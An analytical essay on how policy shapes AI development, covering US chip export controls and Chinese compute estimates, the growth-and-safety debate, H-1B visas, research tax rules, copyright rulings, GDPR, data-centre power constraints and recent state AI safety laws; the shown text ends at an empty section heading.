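Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same calculating speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia about 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% on the most generous assumptions. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips are on average about a seventh as fast. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the calculating speed of the H100, which went on sale in 2022.

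Memory is the biggest limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese companies are only beginning to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so Huawei used up foreign memory it had stockpiled before the December 2024 rule, along with some it smuggled. About a third of the chips it was due to make in 2026 rely on this foreign memory, and half use slower Chinese memory. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

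Huawei also has trouble making processors. Without EUV machines, its manufacturer SMIC can't pack transistors as tightly as TSMC can. In one of the worst failures of the controls, TSMC made about 3 million pieces of silicon for a company secretly buying for Huawei, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Of Huawei's main AI chips of recent years, the Ascend 910C contains two such pieces and the 910B contains one. The chips of both kinds that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would have needed about 2.4 million pieces, so the leak could in principle have supplied them all. SMIC certainly made some, but TSMC made much of what counts as Chinese compute in Taiwan.

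*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) provides a separate check, using satellite pictures of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the researchers counted the cooling units on the roofs to work out how much power the buildings could use. They looked for moving fans and water vapour to see which buildings were running, then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

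The estimate could be off by a factor of two, as Cottier and Bye give a range of 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. One site also can't represent the whole country, and China could spread its chips over many medium-sized sites. But after a broad search, the researchers found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site should grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

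Estimates for the whole country are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented foreign compute to estimate a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The next day, another ChinaTalk writer published an estimate of 2.8 million, based on the work Chinese AI systems do. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate depends on a rough assumption about how many chips are in use at any moment. The writer calculated that the work requires about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then divided by the share in use, which the writer put at 20% but thought could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. That range of shares gives totals from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. Even the highest total is about a quarter of what Nvidia will produce in 2026 alone.

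### How Chinese developers have coped

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 other leaders of the Chinese industry were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). Executives have reasons to complain, since a shortage excuses weak products and encourages subsidies, so turning customers away is stronger evidence than their statements. Moonshot, one of China's leading developers, stopped taking new subscribers after it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 so that it could serve its existing ones.

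Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, which reports Moonshot's decision, also describes a site that is probably mostly empty and so consistent with the shortage. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, chips drawing a full gigawatt would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. China can put up buildings and power stations faster than it can make chips for them.

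Orders for American chips are another sign. Alibaba asked for permission to buy about 950,000 under the 2026 relaxation and got permission for 75,000. If these were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, Alibaba alone requested more compute than Huawei would make all year. It may have inflated its request because it expected to get only part of it, but a company content with Chinese chips wouldn't have asked.

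An attempt to use Huawei's chips delayed one of DeepSeek's models in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. By December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training one, because fewer chips have to work together and a fault does less damage. But Chinese companies are starting to train on domestic chips too. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

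The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentator's overview, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American developers lead by about six and a half months. The institute estimates that they have about 16 times as much training compute, which by itself would imply a lead of 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead by training their own models on the answers of American ones, a practice called *distillation* that export controls on chips do nothing to stop.

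### Did the controls help China's chip industry?

The Treasury had warned that controls would push China into making its own chips, and Huawei's production has risen from about 507,000 AI chips in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025 and an expected 1.5 million in 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the restrictions sped up this growth and made Chinese developers more efficient, which helped their cheap open-weight models spread. The paper describes a possible future in which the world's AI depends more on China than on the United States.

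The controls must have helped Huawei find customers. Before 2022 a Chinese company had little reason to choose a slower chip with worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Such tools improve mainly because people use them and report problems. By forcing companies to use them, the controls may have given Huawei feedback that subsidies couldn't buy.

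China was already trying to make its own chips before the 2022 controls. It set up a national fund for chips in 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend training chip in 2019. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, two years before the wider controls. Since 2025 Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, so part of Huawei's growth comes from Chinese policy. So far that growth replaces only a small part of what China can't buy. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million Nvidia H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

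The argument about efficiency rests mostly on DeepSeek. In December 2024 it published V3, a model trained on 2,048 H800s, the chips with the slowed connections. Its engineers rewrote low-level software so the chips could calculate while waiting for data from one another. The engineers would have had no reason to work around the slow connections if they could have bought H100s. DeepSeek put the rental cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

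But developers everywhere want to save compute, and American ones have found many ways to do so without a shortage. And DeepSeek published its methods, so its competitors could use them on many more chips. A shortage also makes some experiments impossible. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that researchers at Chinese laboratories are less free to try new ideas because they lack compute, and nobody can measure how many discoveries this has prevented.

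### What would have happened without the controls?

We can't observe how AI would have developed in China if it had kept buying Nvidia's best chips, and no other country is similar enough to serve as a comparison in a difference-in-differences study. The evidence for an effect is much better at some points in the chain from the controls to AI development than at others.

The evidence that the controls had an effect is strongest for chips. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 to fit just within American export rules, and no company would otherwise have slowed down a product that customers wanted. The controls therefore changed what the leading AI chip company built. This shows that policy can affect AI development while voters ignore AI, at least when some officials are paying attention.

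The controls probably also changed where companies put data centres. Southeast Asia gained from Chinese demand for rented chips, although it also had cheap land and many other customers.

The compute gap has several other causes. ASML has never had permission to ship an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government, under American pressure, held back the licence in 2019. SMIC's worst problem, the lack of these machines, began three years before the 2022 controls. The public paid even less attention to that decision, so it is further evidence that policy can affect AI development without public attention. American companies also have more money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five of them would spend $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese rivals. Even with free trade in chips, China would have had less compute.

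A rough calculation shows how much this matters for models. If a 16-fold advantage in training compute now produces a lead of six and a half months, each doubling is worth about 1.6 months, since 16 is four doublings. Then:

**months added by the controls = 1.6 × log₂(16 ÷ American advantage without the controls)**

| American compute advantage without the controls | Months the controls added to the lead |
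|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| 4 times | 3.3 |
| 7.5 times, the ratio of spending | 1.8 |
| 16 times | 0 |

The third row probably understates the controls' effect, because Chinese companies would spend more if they could buy better chips, as Alibaba's request suggests. The first row overstates it, since nothing suggests that China would have matched American spending. A plausible estimate is two to four months, minus whatever China gained in efficiency because of the shortage. That is a small effect on the best models, given how much the controls affected hardware. The controls probably have a much bigger effect on how many people China can serve with those models, or how many AI agents it can run at once, because distillation can't replace the chips that such work needs.

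It is too soon to say whether the Treasury was right about the long run. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, while Nvidia's chips get further ahead in how much they can do with each gigabyte. China is unlikely to produce its own EUV machines before 2030. If it later builds a complete chip industry that it wouldn't otherwise have had, the United States will have gained a few years of advantage but lost a means of pressure. Whether that leaves the United States better off depends largely on how soon AGI arrives.

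## Do policies on growth, immigration, tax, copyright, privacy and electricity change AI development?

Officials wrote the chip controls with AI in mind, but most laws that govern AI's other inputs have broader purposes, such as protecting workers or paying for roads. These laws are a better test of the sceptic's claim that general policy barely affects AI, because they can affect it even when neither voters nor officials are thinking about AI.

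### Would slower economic growth make AI safer?

Economic growth is a broad area of policy, since interest rates, trade and schools all affect it. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that slower growth might improve the chances of "friendly AI" (FAI), meaning AI whose goals are good for people.

1. How the future turns out depends mostly on whether people build friendly AI before they build the unfriendly kind.
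2. Research on friendly AI is *serial*. Each insight depends on the one before it, so adding people doesn't speed it up much.
3. Other AI research is more *parallel*. Many teams can work at once and combine their results, and it also gains more from faster computers.
4. Faster growth brings more money and people into both kinds of research.
5. The extra resources therefore help unfriendly AI more, and it arrives after fewer years of thought about safety.

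Suppose safety research takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it, while building a dangerous AI takes 300 team-years. With ten teams, the dangerous AI takes 30 years and safety research finishes first. If a richer world pays for 15 teams, the dangerous AI takes 20 years and safety research finishes five years too late.

Yudkowsky thought wrecking the economy would be risky and achieve little, and he didn't propose it. He had some ideas for raising growth and wondered whether he should keep them to himself.

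Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, replied that the argument depended on too many claims. He counted five, including that advanced AI would come soon and that a theory of stable goals was the main thing missing. He gave each at most a 50% chance of being true, and all five together less than 1%. He guessed that even if all five were true, a year of 1% higher output would make the future only about 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by the 1% chance gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, which he called ridiculously tiny.

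Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, even a moon landing that has already happened. He thought two of Christiano's claims were the same claim and another was irrelevant. He gave odds between 5:1 and 10:1 that the type of AI determines the future, and between 2:1 and 4:1 that safety research is the more serial kind. Multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives a roughly 56% to 73% chance that both are true.

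That is a huge disagreement about probability, but it doesn't change the size of the effect much. Even at 73%, Christiano's guess about the harm comes to only 0.0015%. Yudkowsky cared mainly about whether growth was good or bad on balance, and a tiny fraction of the future may still matter a lot to someone who expects trillions of people to live in it. But then growth's other tiny effects matter too.

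Christiano thought most of those effects were good. He argued that growth speeds up the things people are trying to do, such as teaching and research, more than it speeds up wars, accidents and ageing. A faster-growing world should therefore suffer fewer wars before it reaches advanced AI, and better-educated people might be more willing to delay a dangerous system. Yudkowsky found these benefits vague and asked for a specific story in which they decided the outcome. Another critic accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions but drew the opposite conclusion, that growth makes research more serial, because more productive researchers each get more done in one career before a newcomer has to start again.

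The premise that safety research is serial has also weakened since 2013, because much of that research now consists of experiments on existing models. Many teams can run these experiments at once, and nobody could have run them before the models existed.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a simpler objection, that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other effect could outweigh that of growth. A new cold war, for example, might slow growth while speeding up military research. Events since then have supported the objection. If the world economy had grown by 2% a year from 2013 to 2026 instead of 3%, it would have ended up about 12% smaller, and AI would have had 12% less money if its share had stayed the same. The world's AI compute triples every year, so a 12% shortfall is about six weeks' growth. Meanwhile, investors raised AI's share of the economy many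 times over, until its capital spending was approaching 1% of world output.

A financial crisis could have a larger effect than the one calculated above, because investment falls much further than output. American venture capital fell by more than a third in 2009. Yet neural networks took off three years later, during a weak recovery. Someone who wants to change AI development would do better to look for policies that change the share of the economy spent on AI.

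### Immigration

A company with enough money can usually get more chips, but it can't bring a researcher from Beijing or Bangalore to its San Francisco office without a visa. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) used a sample of 675 researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31% earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. Six of the eight people who introduced the transformer were born outside the United States (Lawfare).

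Immigrants also start many American AI companies. The Institute for Progress found that 25 of the 42 American companies (60%) on a 2025 Forbes list of promising AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder. *Most of America's "Most Promising" AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* (Huang, Arnold and Zwetsloot, 2020) put the share at 66% on the 2019 list. *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies* (Anderson, 2026) reports that 59% of all private American start-ups worth at least $1 billion, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have an immigrant founder. Anderson infers that few of these companies would exist in the United States if their immigrant founders had been kept out.

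That goes too far. The only immigrant Anderson lists for Anthropic is Jack Clark, one of seven founders, and the other six might well have started the company anyway. The share of companies with at least one immigrant founder can also be high even when most founders are native-born. If a quarter of all founders were immigrants, 58% of three-person teams would include one by chance. Stronger evidence is that 55% of Anderson's immigrant-founded companies, or about a third of all the companies he studied, had no native-born founder.

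To learn how visas affect companies, researchers need to compare similar companies that did and didn't get them. The H-1B visa, which lets a company hire a skilled foreigner for up to six years, comes close to allowing this because the government allocates it by lottery. Congress caps the number for businesses at 85,000 a year, and about 450,000 people a year entered the lottery between 2021 and 2026.

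Studies disagree about whether H-1B visas increase invention. *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand* (Borjas, 2026) reviews the evidence. Kerr and Lincoln found in 2010 that patenting increased in the cities where H-1B workers cluster when Congress raised the visa cap, though those cities might have been growing more inventive for other reasons. Doran and colleagues compared companies that won and lost the visa lottery and found no such benefit, while later lottery studies conflict. A working paper cited by Fortune (2025) found that one extra skilled worker raised a start-up's chance of a stock market listing within five years by 23%. *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2026) compared industries with more and less exposure to the higher cap of 1999–2003. It found that incomes rose, but it found no direct effect on patents.

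Most H-1B workers don't do frontier research, so these averages are weak evidence about the few who do. The Jewish scientists who fled Nazi Germany may be a better comparison. Petra Moser and colleagues (2014) found that American patents rose by 31% in the fields of chemistry where these refugees worked, relative to the fields of other German chemists. Many of the new patents came from Americans whom the refugees had drawn into their fields.

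The evidence is clearer on where the work goes when visas run out. Britta Glennon studied multinational companies after the annual cap on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. She compared companies that had depended heavily on H-1B workers with companies that hadn't, using a difference-in-differences design, and also used the later visa lotteries. For each visa a company failed to get, it hired roughly a third of a worker abroad on average. The most international companies hired about 0.9, mostly in Canada, India and China. Glennon told Knowledge at Wharton that patenting at the foreign offices also rose, so the companies weren't moving only routine jobs. For the most international companies, the visa limit moved research abroad much more than it reduced it.

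#### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. Borjas estimates that H-1B workers earn about 15% less than comparable Americans, which saves an employer more than $100,000 per worker over six years, so companies may be willing to pay the fee. In his model, even a fee above $100,000 might not reduce demand much, and would raise at least $5 billion.

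But he modelled a fee with no loopholes, and the real one exempts people already in the United States who change from another visa. Companies turned to recent graduates of American universities, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump’s Other Tariff*. A year later, employers had paid the fee on just over 700 petitions, worth about $70 million. Requests to process visas abroad fell by nearly 97% over two seasons, according to White House figures in Hindustan Times' *$100,000 H-1B visa fee extended by another year* (2026). The White House figures also show that the largest outsourcing companies cut their lottery entries from 24,946 to 2,055, and that the share of entrants with an American master's degree or higher rose from 45% to 66%. A new rule that favours well-paid applicants in the lottery caused some of these changes, and the figures don't separate its effects from the fee's.

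AI laboratories may even have gained. Anderson reports that international students make up 80% of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences at American universities, so most of the people a laboratory wants to hire are already in the country. These candidates now face fewer competitors in a visa lottery that favours high salaries. When a laboratory wants someone from abroad, the $100,000 fee, spread over six years, adds about 5% to a salary of $340,000. A start-up with little cash would find the fee much harder to pay.

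The courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026) reports that one federal judge upheld it in December 2025 and another struck it down in June 2026 as an unauthorised tax. Twenty states brought the second case, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). In July an appeals court refused to let the government resume collecting the fee. Trump still extended it for another year in September 2026, and officials were expected to argue that the July order didn't cover the new proclamation, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026).

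A separate proposal would affect AI more. Caldwell (2026), in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year*, reports that the government wants to charge about $103,000 for every H-1B petition under the cap. The fee would then also apply to graduates of American universities.

The bigger risk for American AI may be that foreign researchers stop coming to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 Chinese researchers in the United States in the 2019 sample were still at American institutions in 2025, despite years of visa delays and suspicion of spying. Only ten had gone to work in China, but one of them was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, so the number who leave can understate the loss. By 2022 American institutions employed 42% of the top researchers at the conference, down from 59% three years earlier, while the share at Chinese institutions had risen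 from 11% to 28%. More Chinese researchers were staying in China. American visa policy may have contributed, but so did the good laboratories that China now had.

### Tax

Companies pay tax on profits, so the timing of their deductions affects how much tax they owe each year. For decades, American companies could deduct research spending in the year they spent the money. A 2017 tax law ended this from 2022, largely to make the law's other tax cuts look affordable. Companies then had to spread the deduction over five years for research at home and fifteen for research abroad, and the law explicitly counted software development as research.

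Under the 2022 rule, a start-up that took in $10 million in its first year and spent $10 million on programmers could deduct only a tenth of that spending that year. It therefore owed tax on $9 million, or $1.89 million at the 21% rate, despite having made no profit. It could deduct the rest in later years, if it stayed in business.

Tax breaks for research can have large effects on companies like that. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) studied a British reform of 2008 that extended a generous research subsidy to somewhat larger companies. Companies just below the new size limit roughly doubled their research spending and raised their patenting by about 60%, compared with those just above it. Mary Cowx and colleagues estimate that the most research-intensive companies cut research by about $12 billion in the first year of the American change.

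AI companies spent far more on research while the rule delaying tax deductions for it was in force. The rule took effect eleven months before ChatGPT came out, and Congress didn't restore the immediate deduction for domestic research until July 2025. It may have hurt many small software companies, but it plainly didn't hold back the field. An investor who expects AI to transform the economy won't be put off by a delayed deduction. Companies must still spread deductions for research abroad over fifteen years, which gives American companies a reason to keep their laboratories in the United States.

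The 2025 law also let companies deduct the full cost of equipment, including chips, in the year they buy it. Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017) compared industries that normally deduct equipment costs over many years with industries that deduct them sooner, during two earlier rounds of accelerated deductions. Investment in eligible equipment rose by about 10% in 2001–2004 and 17% in 2008–2010, and small companies responded nearly twice as strongly as large ones.

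Letting companies deduct the full price of equipment at once helps AI chips less than most equipment, because companies could already write chips off over about five years. At a 7% discount rate, the immediate deduction is worth about 2.3% of the price, or $700 on a $30,000 chip. Even if companies responded by ordering 10% more chips, the increase would equal only about a month's growth in compute at recent rates. When factories can't make enough chips to meet demand, part of the tax break goes to Nvidia through higher prices.

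State taxes have more influence over where the chips go. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster, gave up close to $1 billion this way in the 2023 fiscal year. The state legislature's auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Most of it would presumably have gone to other states with exemptions, so the states together gave up a lot of revenue to change where data centres were built and gained few extra ones.

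### Copyright

Developers copy text and pictures to train models, and copyright law normally requires permission for copying. Some governments made exceptions before ChatGPT was released. Japan has allowed copying for data analysis, including by companies, since 2019. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine texts they can lawfully read, and lets anyone else do so unless the owner objects. Singapore added a similar exception in 2021.

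Christian Handke and colleagues compared countries before these reforms and found that data mining made up a smaller share of academic research in countries where it required the copyright owner's consent. This is fairly weak evidence, because countries with permissive laws differ in other ways, and it covers only academic research. Japan has had one of the world's most permissive copyright laws for seven years without producing a frontier developer. Its copyright exception can't make up for a shortage of chips, money or researchers.

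In the United States, the answer depends on *fair use*, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges consider, among other things, whether the copier made something new and whether the copying harmed the market for the original.

| Case | Decision or settlement | What it means for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, February 2025 | Copying legal summaries to build a rival search tool was not fair use | Training a direct competitor is risky |
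| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated ones was not | How a company gets its data matters |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Meta won, because the authors had little evidence of harm to their market | Authors with better evidence might win |
| Bartz settlement, September 2025 | Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book | Piracy is expensive, but the models survive |

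In the June case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup compared training a model to teaching children to write, which copyright law doesn't forbid. Judge Vince Chhabria, in the June case against Meta, thought this was a poor comparison because a model can flood the market with competing books. If higher courts adopt Chhabria's view, developers may need licences for much of their training data.

The Anthropic settlement was the largest in American copyright history, but it came to about 15% of what the company spent in 2025. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle, because damages for deliberate infringement can reach $150,000 a work, or more than $70 billion for about 480,000 works. The company had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, which Alsup allowed. Buying 480,000 second-hand books at, say, $10 each would have cost under $5 million. So the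 ruling changed how developers obtain books, but they can still get them.

Smaller companies are more vulnerable to copyright suits. Ross, the start-up that Thomson Reuters sued, closed in 2021, four years before the ruling, because it couldn't raise money while fighting the case. If training on copyrighted work required licences, many universities couldn't afford them, though OpenAI and Google could. That would further concentrate the industry in the few companies that already dominate it.

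Developers can also train models abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over its picture generator, but in 2025 it dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. The British government had proposed a copyright exception for AI developers in December 2024, which musicians and writers strongly opposed. Whether or not Britain adopts an exception, its law will have limited influence over models that companies train elsewhere, such as in Virginia.

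### Privacy

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. A company needs a legal basis to use personal data, must limit what it collects, and can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The law covers people in Europe wherever the company is, so a company can't avoid it by moving a laboratory to California, though it can avoid much of it by not offering a product in Europe.

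The study most relevant to AI, by Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024), used records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than expected based on the American companies. Most of them were not training AI models, but any that wanted to would have less data to use.

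Investment and app launches also fell. Jian Jia and colleagues (2021) found that the number of venture deals for European technology companies fell by about a quarter relative to American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the rate of new launches halved. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so the fall in launches is more worrying. Some of the products that never appeared might have been valuable, though some would have made money by misusing people's data, which legislators intended to stop.

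None of these studies covers the years since ChatGPT, and Europe's weakness in AI has other causes, including less venture capital and more expensive electricity. The GDPR's effect on AI products is easiest to see when a regulator acts. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access after adding age checks and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while Italians increased their use of tools to bypass the block.

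After the Italian order, OpenAI gave users in other countries the same control over training. More often, privacy rules only delay AI in Europe. Meta postponed training on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 after Irish regulators objected, and started about a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that developers may train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest in doing so, which would make such delays less likely.

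Privacy law also affects what kind of AI people build. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police contracts. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more surveillance video later produced more commercial software. China's government had, in effect, subsidised facial recognition with its citizens' data. A country that denies companies such data will probably get less facial recognition, even if it gets as much AI overall.

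### Electricity and land

A developer can build a data centre in a year or two, but connecting it to the grid can take much longer. The utility has to check that its lines can carry the load and may need to build new ones. New power stations also wait to connect, and the typical American power project that started operating in 2023 had applied five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Local governments decide on zoning, noise and water, and state regulators decide who pays for the new lines.

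No study of these delays is as good as Glennon's work on visas, but several governments have refused new data centres, which provides a rough test. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019 and cautiously resumed in 2022. During the pause, developers turned to Johor, across the strait in Malaysia, which had almost no capacity and became one of the fastest-growing clusters in Asia. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new sites around Dublin after 2021, but existing ones kept growing, and by 2024 data centres used 22% of the country's electricity.

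American companies have moved shorter distances. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre, partly over its use of water. In response, the developer continued the project outside the city limits and changed the design to cool the chips with much less water.

Developers can also generate their own power. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI turned a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre in 122 days and ran it on gas turbines until the grid could supply enough power. Campaigners objected that most of the turbines had no air-pollution permits. The company put turbines for its next site across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run them as temporary equipment without a permit. Generating power this way gets harder as more companies try it, because turbine makers have years of orders to fill.

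Local opposition has nevertheless become an obstacle to building data centres. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks it, counted $18 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked and $46 billion they had delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of the blocked projects will have moved to other towns. But in 2026 legislators in several states proposed halting construction altogether, and bans in enough states could force companies to build fewer data centres or go abroad.

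Policy could also speed up construction. Grids have to meet demand on the hottest and coldest days, so they have spare power the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025) calculated that American grids could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers accepted cuts averaging 0.25% of their yearly use. That is 40 times the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025. The researchers did not account for local bottlenecks in the wires, so the practical figure is lower. Texas adopted a version of this idea in 2025 with a law that lets its grid operator cut off large new users in an emergency. Such a rule could bring forward more compute than any plausible change to the tax treatment of chips, and hardly any voters would notice it.

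### Comparing the levers

The sizes here are rough judgements about the effect of realistic changes in policy, not of extreme ones such as closing the borders.

| Lever | Size of effect on AI | Speed | Strength of evidence | What mainly changes | Does the work move elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Very small | Decades | Weak; mostly argument | Pace | No |
| Immigration | Large for one country, smaller for the world | Years | Good on location, mixed on invention | Place | Often, to offices abroad or laboratories at home |
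| Tax | Small for rich developers, larger for start-ups | One to three years | Good for ordinary companies, thin for AI | Place, and pace for small companies | Yes, especially between states |
| Copyright | Small so far; large if courts require licences | Slow, then sudden | Weak | Direction, and who can compete | Sometimes, since companies can train abroad |
| Privacy | Moderate in Europe, small for the world | One to two years | Good on apps and investment, weak on frontier AI | Direction and place | Partly; Europe gets some products late |
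| Electricity and land | Moderate, and growing | Months to years | Mostly individual cases | Place; pace if many areas refuse | Usually, until spare power runs out |

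## What changes when attention rises, and is it worth seeking?

Tax, visa and electricity rules affected AI while few voters saw the connection. Since 2023, with far more people paying attention to AI, legislators have also written many laws about AI itself. These laws need not increase policy's effect on AI, because a legislature can pass many laws that only require companies to do what they already do.

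### Laws that passed and laws that didn't

California made the first big attempt. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger. A year later he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* calls a big comeback. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, follow those plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a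 model down.

New York's RAISE Act got weaker after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with rules like California's. The agreement removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* describes the text as severely weakened. Alex Bores, who wrote the act, then ran for Congress and lost his primary after an industry super PAC spent millions against him.

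Illinois went further than either state in 2026. Its SB 315 has similar transparency rules and adds yearly outside audits to check whether companies follow their own safety policies. It passed the state House unanimously despite opposition from technology trade groups. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that the industry, by blocking federal rules, gave states time to pass stronger ones, and that each stronger state law raises the minimum that safety campaigners will accept from Congress. Transformer suggested accrediting auditors as a next step. A few months later Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up schemes for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors.

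Opponents of state AI laws kept trying to override them after the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025. That December, Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding broadband grants and other funding from states that had them, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Two months later, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to a Utah transparency bill, although a Republican had sponsored it and it included protections for children. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* called the bill fairly light-touch. The White House may have stopped that bill, but it didn't stop Illinois from adopting a frontier safety law. In September, a congressional office listed Illinois, California and New York as the states whose frontier safety laws a federal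 bill would replace, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

Congress did much less. The only AI bill it passed between January 2025 and August 2026 made it a crime to share "revenge porn" and sexual deepfakes, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, though the yearly defence bill also contained rules on military AI.

| Measure | What happened | Effect on developers by December 2026 |
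|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | None directly |
| Ten-year federal ban on enforcing state AI laws | The Senate removed it in July 2025 | None |
| California's SB 53 | It took effect in January 2026 | Probably small, since the leaders already published safety plans |
| New York's RAISE Act | Hochul signed a weaker version, which starts in January 2027 | Little yet |
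| Illinois's SB 315 | It starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Little yet |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Newsom signed them in September 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | The government imposed and lifted them in June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew both models from the public |
| White House accord on safety | Six companies signed it in September 2026 | Developers have until 31 December to hire outside auditors |

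### What developers have done differently

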